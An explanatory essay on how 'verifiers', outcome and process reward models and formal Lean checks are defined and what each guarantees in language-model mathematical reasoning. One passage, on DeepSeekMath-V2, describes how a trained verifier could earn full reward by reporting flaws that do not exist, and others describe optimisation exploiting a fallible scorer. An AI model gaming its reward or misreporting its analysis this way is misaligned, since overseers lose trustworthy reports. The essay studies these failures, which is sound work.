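Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) argued in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that a scorer trained on outcomes is a value model, or value function. They had first called it a verifier, and *AutoPSV* (2024) cites their paper under its earlier title, "Outcome-supervised verifiers for planning in mathematical reasoning".

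Their proof generalises the earlier calculation, which gave 0.8 for the GSM8K verifier, to any opening. If n of the sampled solutions start with the same steps and k of those end in the right answer, the score with the smallest penalty is k / n, the observed success rate. The result assumes the network can fit every opening separately. Long openings seldom recur word for word, so a real scorer has to generalise from similar ones, and its estimates can be wrong.

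Yu and colleagues call the same model's score a "reward" when the final answer is written and a "value" when it isn't. To test whether the difference matters, they used GSM8K and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Starting with 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step 4 − 3 = 1 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make 24.

One study trained three scorers: one on outcomes, one on whether each step was correct, and one on whether each step was both correct and helpful for reaching the answer. The two kinds of step label agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K but only 56.9% of the time in the Game of 24.

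The choice of scorer mattered little on GSM8K. When a scorer was used to select which partial solutions to continue, from 20 candidates at a time, 65.8% of the final solutions were correct with the outcome scorer and 65.9% with the scorer for correct steps. In the Game of 24, the outcome scorer raised the share of correct solutions from about 10% to about 80%, while the scorer for correct steps failed to guide the search. But the two were closer when used to choose among 20 finished solutions, where 60.3% of games were solved with the scorer for correct steps and 65.3% with the outcome scorer. A finished solution shows whether the numbers made 24, so scoring it requires no prediction.

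### Losing the word "supervised"

Lightman and colleagues still used the full names, "outcome-supervised reward model" and "process-supervised reward model", in May 2023. By September, *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) used "outcome reward model" for a model separate from its value function. *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (2023), from the same month, used an intermediate form, "outcome-based reward model".

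The earliest known uses of "process reward model" are in a paper by Yu and colleagues from November 2023 and in *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) from December. Both papers also use "outcome reward model". The dates are approximate because authors often revise papers after posting them, as Yu and colleagues did. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that process reward models were "originally called process-supervised reward models".

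Without "supervised", the names no longer clearly refer to training labels. Wang and colleagues instead distinguish the models by what they score, with an ORM giving one score to a whole solution and a PRM giving one to each step. They therefore list Li's step-aware verifier as a PRM, although the DeepMind team's results table had listed it as an ORM. They also list the GSM8K verifier as an ORM, even though it gave a score after every token by default.

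### Process labels made from outcomes

Wang and colleagues wanted a PRM without paying people to label steps. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which is the chance of success. To label a step, they have a language model finish the solution several times from that point, then run the answer check on each result. They describe two ways to turn the results into a label:

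- A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer.
- A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise.

In the invented cookie cases, the wrong opening, 4 × 12 = 48 cookies, gets a higher soft label (0.7) than the correct opening, 4 × 2 = 8 dozen (0.2). Both openings get a hard label of 1.

The soft label is closely related to ordinary outcome supervision. In an ORM's training data, a step's label also comes from a single continuation, the one the generator wrote. A soft label averages the outcomes of several continuations from the same point, which makes it less noisy but takes more computation.

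For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues used hard labels based on eight continuations per step. They had checked the method by labelling 160 GSM8K steps themselves. With four continuations, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time, but agreement fell with more continuations. More attempts give a wrong step more chances to be labelled 1. If a generator recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with four attempts and 57% with eight.

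When the resulting scorer chose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, its choice had the right answer on 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 rather than from models like theirs. None of these tests measured how often the chosen solutions had wrong steps.

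*Math-Shepherd* also uses the older name, calling its model a "verifier" in the results sections when it is used to choose among finished solutions and a "reward model" when its scores are used to train a generator.

### The Qwen team separates the two

In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team reported problems with the PRMs they had trained in this way. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. They argue that labels from sampled continuations train a PRM to predict whether the solution will succeed, as a value model does.

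The researchers trained scorers with 7 billion parameters on four sets of labels and gave each scorer two tests. In the first, the scorer chose one of eight solutions to each problem and was graded only on whether the final answer was correct. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on solutions with mistakes and accuracy on solutions without them, and it is low if either accuracy is low.

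| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The scorer trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding mistakes, although it had the smallest training set. The four scorers differed little in how often they led to right answers, and majority voting beat them all with 66.2%. The comparison between continuations and the language-model judge is the fairest, because the team used the same problems and solutions for both.

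A test that counts only final answers also can't penalise a scorer for approving a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the scorer trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located the mistake 3.8% of the time, averaged over four collections of problems, while the scorer trained on human labels located it 38.2% of the time.

Soft labels caused another problem because they often give a correct step a value below 1, such as the 0.2 for 4 × 2 = 8 dozen. The team's best solution was to keep only the training examples where the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the mistake was. Training on the remaining 40% or so of the data worked about as well on ProcessBench as training on the full set with the judge's labels. On the filtered data, hard labels did much better than soft ones.

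The two kinds of score also need different treatment when a system ranks finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues could multiply step scores because each estimated whether one more step was correct. A chance of success already takes the rest of the solution into account, so multiplying these chances counts later steps more than once. Suppose one solution's scores rise from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.95, while another's stay at 0.5 throughout. Ranking by the lowest score, as Wang and colleagues did, picks the second solution. The last score, which is based on the whole solution, strongly favours the first. In the Qwen team's tests, the last score worked best for scorers trained on continuations, while multiplying or taking the minimum worked better for those trained on human or language-model judgments.

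Zhang and colleagues also found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They concluded that these models had come to work more like ORMs. The team also used its own 72-billion-parameter ORM to score partial solutions, and the model reached 38.9 on ProcessBench, ahead of several smaller models called PRMs. Its size probably helped, but the result shows that we can tell little about how well a model finds mistakes from whether it is called an ORM or a PRM.

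### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

Later authors did not all adopt the Qwen team's distinction. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) still defines the two models by their supervision. Lambert's textbook is closer to the Qwen team's view, noting that a PRM's labels mark whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a PRM's step score in almost the opposite way, as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. An ideal PRM would score the opening 4 × 2 = 8 dozen near 1 by Lambert's definition and at 0.2 by the guide's.

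The guide also uses the term "ORM" too broadly. It states that for math and code, an ORM's score "reduces to exact-match verification". By that description, the answer check would count as an ORM, although it is not a trained model and needs the reference answer.

Other works use both meanings of a PRM score. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines PRMs as judges of step correctness, but then describes the success of continuations as "a proxy for correctness" and treats an estimate of 0.6 as 60% confidence in the steps so far. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) says a PRM can work "either as a value model or as a reward model". *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) lists human annotation, sampled continuations and automated judging as common sources of PRM labels.

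*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to give two scores, one for correctness so far and one for the chance of success, and ranked solutions by a weighted sum. In a preliminary test, a scorer of correctness was better at detecting mistakes in early steps, and a value model was better in later ones. With solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, the combined scorer averaged 68.3% across three problem sets, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary PRM.

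Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, instead trained a PRM to predict a single number that combines the two:

target = step label + γᵐ × share of continuations that succeed

Here m is the number of steps left, assuming the continuations are equally long, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to distant outcomes. With γ = 0.9 and two steps left, the correct cookie opening has a target of 1 + 0.81 × 0.2, or about 1.16, and the wrong one has a target of 0 + 0.81 × 0.7, or about 0.57. The correct opening now ranks higher, but its target can't be a probability because it is above 1.

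## What a learned verifier and a formal verifier each guarantee

A learned scorer will sometimes accept a wrong solution, whatever quantity it estimates. How much this matters depends on how many of the solutions it scores are wrong.

### How much an acceptance is worth

Suppose a learned verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If a generator produces 10,000 solutions and 500 are correct, the verifier accepts 450 correct solutions and 475 wrong ones, so about 49% of the accepted solutions are correct. On harder problems, where only 10 of 10,000 solutions are correct, the same verifier accepts 9 correct solutions and about 500 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of the accepted solutions are correct.

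In general, if a share p of all solutions is correct, and the verifier accepts a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones,

share of accepted solutions that are correct = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

For a sound checker, b is 0, so the formula gives 100% however rare correct solutions are. Such a checker may still reject many correct solutions. If it accepts only 40% of them, it accepts 200 of the 10,000 solutions in the easier case and 4 in the harder one, all correct.

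Testing can show that a learned verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions, but on hard problems the acceptance rate for wrong solutions has to be extremely low. If only 0.1% of all solutions are correct, the verifier can accept no more than about one in 110,000 wrong solutions for 99% of the solutions it accepts to be correct. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test it on about 330,000 wrong solutions similar to those it will judge in use, and see it accept none.

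### Searching for a high score

A system that samples until a fallible verifier accepts a solution will eventually get an acceptance, even on a problem the generator can't solve. If every solution is wrong and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions independently, the chance of at least one acceptance is 40% after ten solutions and 99.4% after a hundred. A sound checker would reject them all, and the system could report that it had failed.

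Returning the highest-scoring solution can be worse than returning an accepted one at random. The verifier in the example is 18 times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, but that ratio may be smaller among the highest scores. Suppose 1% of correct solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones score above 0.99, a ratio of 10. In the easier case, 5 correct solutions and 9 or 10 wrong ones would score that high, so about a third of the top scorers would be correct, compared with 49% of all accepted solutions. This could happen if the verifier learned to overweight a feature found in a few wrong solutions, which would also explain why the GSM8K verifier did worse with more than about 400 candidates.

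The problem would disappear if 99% of the solutions scoring 0.99 were correct. But few solutions get such extreme scores, so researchers have little data for measuring errors there. Training a generator on the scores makes the errors even harder to measure, because the verifier then scores a different mix of solutions from the one researchers used to measure its error rates.

### What a formal proof leaves open

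When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it guarantees only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. If a translator repeats the wrong solution's misreading and writes Beth's problem as 4 × 12 = 16 × 3, the kernel will accept a proof that each person eats 3 cookies. The acceptance calculation therefore also applies to a system with a learned translator. Suppose the kernel is perfect, the translator turns 2% of wrong solutions into true statements, and the whole system accepts 90% of correct solutions. In the harder case, only about 4% of the solutions it accepts are correct.

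This risk is easier to control when many proofs share one formal statement, because a mathematician has to check that statement only once. For word problems, someone would have to check a new translation for each problem.

Even experts can find it hard to match formal and informal mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. The company said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written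 paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean kernel's check gives a reader good reason to believe the theorem, but not the argument in the paper.

A formal proof can also establish less than its headline claim. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of another prize problem. After a group of physicists reviewing the work released the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He argued that the code proves a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description does not accept unless the solver also proves further properties. If he is right, the proof could be valid at every step without answering that part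 of the prize question. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he described the reviewers' assessment of this result as mainly a check that the Lean code matches the claims made in words.

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but this is a smaller worry than mistranslation. The kernel is a fixed program that people can inspect, and a second, independently written kernel can recheck the same proof. If someone finds a bug, developers can fix it and rerun every proof. Reading a learned verifier's code offers no comparable way to find and fix its errors.

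A formal verifier can't give a verdict on a problem that nobody has formalised. The lack of a formal proof is then weak evidence about whether a solution is correct, just as finding one subset with the wrong sum doesn't settle a subset sum problem. Someone has to formalise the problem, read the solution carefully, or accept the error rates of a learned verifier.

### When a learned verifier can be sound

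Language models in 2025 were not good enough to solve complex problems formally, so Balcan, Blum and colleagues asked in *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) what guarantees a learned verifier could offer instead. OpenAI's Lean proofs have since weakened the premise, but the question still matters for any reasoning still written in ordinary language.

In their framework, a verifier takes a problem and the steps so far, and outputs yes if the latest step is a legitimate inference. It accepts a solution if it outputs yes at every step. Learning means choosing a verifier from a set H of candidates, and the main assumption is that one of them is perfect.

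What they call a simple verifier learns from random solutions, each with a label showing its first faulty step, if it has one. The goal is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned verifier errs on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same source. Rejecting a wrong solution at the wrong step counts as an error too. The method is to pick any candidate that makes no mistakes on the examples. A candidate with an error rate above ε survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so enough examples will probably eliminate every bad candidate. If |H| is the number of candidates, it is enough to have

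m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With a million candidates and ε and δ both at 1%, that comes to about 1,840 examples. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 70.

If only 0.1% of solutions are correct, a verifier can meet the 1% goal and still accept ten wrong solutions for every correct one. The guarantee fails once a generator uses the verifier's feedback to revise its solutions. Balcan and colleagues describe a generator that replaces the step the verifier rejected and tries again until the verifier accepts. The revised solutions no longer come from the source of the training examples, and every retry is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake.

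Their stricter goal is a trustable verifier. On most problems, it must reject every faulty solution, including ones unlike anything in its training data, which makes it sound on those problems in the logical sense. It is γ-complete if it accepts at least a share γ of the correct solutions, weighted by how often each occurs. A solution counts as correct if it belongs to the set produced by a trusted source, which they call a gold standard reasoner.

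If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner is given them all, the formula above still holds, with m counting problems. The learner treats every departure from the correct solutions as an example of a mistake. If the only approved cookie solution starts with 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, every other possible first step becomes a negative example, as does every later departure. Any faulty solution must depart from the approved ones at some step, so a verifier that rejects all such departures is sound. This method requires a finite list of possible steps. It also rejects a correct solution that starts with 2 × 12 = 24 cookies per batch, unless the trusted source includes it.

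When each problem has exactly one approved solution, a program can use the verifier to write that solution. It tries every possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then does the same for each later step until the solution is complete. Balcan and colleagues call this surprising because people usually expect checking a proof to be easier than finding one, an expectation the GSM8K team had also relied on.

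Most problems have too many correct solutions to list. If the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, it can still achieve soundness by keeping every candidate verifier that fits the examples and accepting a solution only when all of those verifiers accept it. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the learner never accepts a faulty solution. But the number of examples needed grows in proportion to |H|, the number of candidates, instead of its logarithm. With a million candidates and δ at 1%, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems needs up to about 693 million examples by the bound in the proof.

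A better method would not remove this growth in general. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which the learner sees only correct solutions and must guess which unseen group of solutions is faulty. With a million candidates and at most 250,000 examples, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting some faulty ones.

Even fewer examples are needed if the candidates have a helpful structure. Suppose a solution can use 20 kinds of step, and each candidate verifier permits some selection of them. There are then 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the 20 kinds of step. This is close to learning which rules a formal system allows. For a neural network reading English, however, nobody can confirm that any setting of its parameters is a perfect verifier, so the theorems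 do not establish that existing scorers are sound.

### Formal tools combined with learned scorers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts verifiers into symbolic, learned and hybrid types. Its example of a hybrid runs tests, then uses a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety. Other researchers have combined formal and learned parts to judge correctness itself, and the guarantee then depends on which part makes the final decision.

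*Safe*, by Liu and colleagues, translates single steps into Lean but relies on a learned model to judge the solution. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network, using labels from the answer check, to turn the sequence of Lean results into a score between 0 and 1. They then combined this score with one from a PRM. Accepting only solutions in which Lean had confirmed every step that needed checking would have rejected too many correct ones. If the prover succeeds on 80% of correct steps, a correct solution with six steps that need checking passes only 26% of the time.

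The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems with a right final answer when each method chose from five solutions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution, no choice | 49.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Lean results alone | 55.1 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| PRM alone | 58.1 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| PRM and an ORM | 59.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| PRM and Lean results (*Safe*) | 60.0 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
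| Perfect choice | 70.8 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The Lean results alone did nearly as well as the PRM, although they reduce each step to one of four states. Adding them to the PRM helped with all three generators. With Llama 3.1, however, adding an ORM instead helped almost as much, with a difference of two problems out of 500. Lean's contribution is clearer with DeepSeek-Math. Checking a step with Lean took roughly four to eight times as many language model calls as scoring it with a PRM. Each Lean proof keeps its guarantee, but the combined score has none, so a solution with a false step can still get the highest score.

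*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses formal tools to label training data. In one example, the premises are that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. A solution can validly conclude B from A and "A implies B". If it then concludes C from B and "A implies B", that step is invalid because it needs "B implies C". Z3, an automated solver, finds the mistake by searching for a case in which the cited premises are true and the conclusion is false, such as one where B is true and C is false.

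The team used Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, and trained PRMs to predict the labels. They then tested the PRMs on steps written in ordinary language. On ProcessBench, the probability that a PRM based on a Qwen model scored a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8%. When this PRM chose among seven solutions, average accuracy on four collections of math problems rose from 64.8% to 66.2%. The formal tools make the labels very reliable, but the trained PRM still scores the wrong step above the correct one in about one pair in seven.

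Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, classes PRMs as learned verifiers because they predict whether a step is correct instead of checking it against a specification. *VeriBound* (2026) cites the work by Kamoi and colleagues under what seems to be an earlier title, "Training step-level reasoning verifiers with formal verification tools", in which "verifiers" are the learned models and "verification tools" the formal ones. *LeanPRM* (2026) also calls its trained models verifiers, and uses Lean to supervise the checking of proofs in ordinary language.

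### A learned verifier for written proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for whole proofs without a formal checker. It reads a proof in ordinary language, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs in the same way, and the training reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and theirs. The team then used the verifier's scores to train a proof generator, with "the verifier as the reward model", so both names apply to the same model.

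A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that did not exist. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. After they added its judgment to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, so they are not independent evidence.

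For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passes all 64 checks. The analyses vary, so repeated checking can find a flaw that a single check misses. If the verifier detects a flaw 20% of the time, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is less than one in a million. If it detects the flaw 1% of the time, the chance is 53%. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw the verifier can never detect, whereas in the interactive proofs of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, it lowers the chance of accepting any false statement.

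The training method could preserve such blind spots. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and a proof was labeled 1 if repeated analyses found no genuine flaw. A proof with a flaw that the verifier never detects would enter its training data as an example of good reasoning. Shao and colleagues checked the automatic labels against experts' judgments and report that they agreed well.

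Experts also graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. This is strong evidence that a learned verifier can be useful well beyond checking final answers, but it comes from 24 problems in three contests, and human graders had to establish that the proofs were right.

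### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, some with Lean proofs. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

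The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, among other changes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Lean's kernel would not accept an argument that a sign error invalidates, so either the faulty manuscript had no Lean proof or its Lean proof differed from the text, as in the Navier–Stokes case.

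After the withdrawals, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and Infobae gave the same figure in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean verification.

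Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. He argues that open science requires it. A record of these failures would also help outsiders with the acceptance calculation, because how far to trust an unformalised proof depends partly on how often the model was right before anyone selected results for publication.

For now, specialists do much of the checking. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread through several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified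 ones first.

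## Whether the word "verifier" misleads

In 2021, the GSM8K team used "verifier" for a model trained on the results of an answer check. By the end of 2024, researchers were also using the word for the answer check itself.

### Verifiable rewards

The newer use spread with a training method that Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. The method, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", replaces the reward model with a "verification function", a program that gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The team also called these programs verifiers.

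The training set had 29,946 prompts. Half came from GSM8K and MATH, where the program checks the answer. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs. The best 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Adding a reward model's scores to the programs' rewards made the results noisier and lowered accuracy on GSM8K.

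On math problems, "verifiable" describes only the final answer. The lucky cookie solution would earn the full 10 points.

In his textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert also counts unit tests as verification functions. These run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. His example is a function for Fibonacci numbers, which must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. An incorrect function that handles 0 and 1 correctly but returns 55 for every larger input would pass all three. More tests would catch it, but a finite list of tests can't cover every input.

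### One word for several devices

*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), an overview of errors in such rewards, uses "verifier" for every device in the table below. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that researchers ask for a verdict.

| Device | What it checks a solution against | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | A stored final answer | Refuses correct answers in another form, accepts lucky ones |
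| Unit tests | Expected outputs for chosen inputs | Accept programs that fail on other inputs |
| Proof kernel | The rules of a formal system | The formal statement may not match the problem |
| Trained scorer | Patterns learned from labelled examples | Accepts wrong solutions, refuses correct ones |
| Prompted judge | A reference answer, or only its instructions | Makes both kinds of error, and odd text can fool it |

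An important difference between these devices is whether they need the right answer. According to *Checking the Checkers*, all verifiers depend on "a trusted answer key or test". But Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, define verification as scoring candidate solutions "without access to ground-truth labels". The Tülu answer check fits only the first description, while the GSM8K verifier fits only the second because it scores solutions without access to the right answer.

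Each work includes methods that don't meet its own condition. *Checking the Checkers* includes process reward models, although Lightman and colleagues' PRM scored solutions without an answer key. Venktesh and colleagues include rule-based checks and complain that these fail to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes", an error that can only occur when a check compares an answer with a reference answer. Their list of 42 methods also includes the GSM8K verifier, under the name "Naive ORM".

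"Verifier" is now also used for scorers that check more than correctness. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study, describes learned verifiers that check each step of a solution for properties such as correctness, safety or "preference alignment". In 2021, OpenAI researchers called a scorer of people's preferences a reward model, so this broader use removes a distinction the two names may once have marked.

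### Learned, sound and model-based verifiers

Researchers now often add an adjective to "verifier" when they need to be precise. Bhat calls PRMs "learned verifiers" but classes them as reward "modelling" and programmatic checks as reward "verification", which implies that a learned verifier does not verify. Bhat also warns that "verification" in the paper doesn't mean full formal correctness. The method builds programs from ten kinds of component, and six of them include a learned part that testing can support but not prove correct.

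Other writers prefer "imperfect", as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, the 2025 study of 500 competition problems. A complexity theorist might find "imperfect verifier" nearly contradictory and "sound verifier" redundant.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares learned verifiers with sound ones in an experiment on best-of-N selection with up to 2,048 candidate programs. When the verifier ran the programs, the true quality of the chosen program rose steadily to 0.831 as N grew. With a learned verifier, the chosen program's score kept rising, but its true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104.

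The same experiment includes a "soundness metric", which fell from 1.00 to 0.13 as the number of candidates grew. *Verify to Amplify* similarly analyses verification with a "soundness budget", and counts a soundness mistake whenever the verifier places the first faulty step too late. In logic, soundness is all or nothing, but these uses are turning "sound", the adjective that was supposed to restore the guarantee, into a matter of degree too.

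"Model-based" is even less reliable, because researchers use it for nearly opposite things. Huang and colleagues use "model-based verifier" for a language model that compares answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, uses the same phrase in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) for a verifier that works from an explicit description of a domain, such as which actions are possible and what each one changes. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), his group proposes using language models to help experts write these descriptions, but does not trust the models to verify anything.

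*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a reward model as a "verifier with margin δ" for a task if every correct response to a problem scores at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Suppose the correct cookie solution scores 0.9, the lucky one 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, and the task counts the lucky one as incorrect. The margin among these three is 0.3. A scorer that sometimes ranks a wrong solution above a correct one doesn't meet this definition, and the GSM8K verifier did this often enough that accuracy fell when it chose among many sampled solutions.

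Readers can no longer tell from "verifier" alone what kind of verifier to expect. But these adjectives don't prove that the bare word ever misled anyone. People began to say "acoustic guitar" only after electric guitars appeared, and the word "guitar" had not misled them before then.

### Whether the word promises a guarantee

The argument that "verifier" misleads depends on three claims: that the word implies a guarantee, that a learned scorer provides none, and that the word leads readers to expect one.

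Everyday English supports the claim about the word's meaning, because verifying an answer means establishing that it is right, while checking it can also show that it is wrong.

In 1976, Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his objection that a researcher who uses such names is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question". McDermott advised calling the main loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine's summary of McDermott's paper, which shares its title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, includes "theorem" among the wishful names. "Theorem" is a closer parallel to "verifier" because both words come from logic.

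McDermott's test gives a mixed result for the GSM8K verifier. If Cobbe and colleagues had called it G0034, they could still have reported their main finding, that a small model with G0034 slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model about 30 times its size. But they would have needed separate evidence that G0034 verifies solutions, and their remark about coarse heuristics suggests that it does something less thorough.

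Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe two related faults. A suggestive definition gives a technical meaning to a word with attractive everyday connotations, such as "reading comprehension", so that authors get the connotations without having to argue for them. Overloading uses a term with a precise technical meaning for something else. Their example is "deconvolution", which means reversing a convolution, a kind of filtering. Deep learning researchers began using it for a different operation, and one paper tried to avoid confusion by writing "upconvolution (deconvolution)". The DeepMind team's phrase for reward models, "also known as verifiers", serves a similar purpose by giving readers both names.

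Lipton and Steinhardt argue that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later papers confuse readers whether they adopt the term or replace it. They wrote three years before the GSM8K paper and don't discuss verifiers, but they predicted the difficulty that followed. Lightman and colleagues replaced "verifier" with "reward model", and Wang and colleagues used both for one model. Readers of either paper had to work out that the two names referred to the same kind of model.

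Defenders of the word can reply that machine learning researchers had used "verifier" and "verification" for fallible classifiers for decades. This is a good defence of the word choice, but a logician or a journalist who doesn't know that usage could still be misled.

A more general defence is that "verifier" names a role, which a model can have even if it does the job badly, just as a proofreader who misses mistakes is still a proofreader. Many researchers use the word this way. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for instance, compares one rule-based verifier with 13 model-based ones on 168 examples, and describes general-purpose language models that "could serve as a verifier when prompted". The verifier's role in this case is to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer.

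The defence fits the GSM8K verifier less well, because its role was only to rank solutions, and "ranker" would have described that accurately.

A different reply is that computer scientists have disputed the use of the word even for proofs about programs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read, discuss and reuse its proof, and that nobody would do this for proofs about programs because they are so long and dull. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but not how a physical computer will behave when it runs the program.

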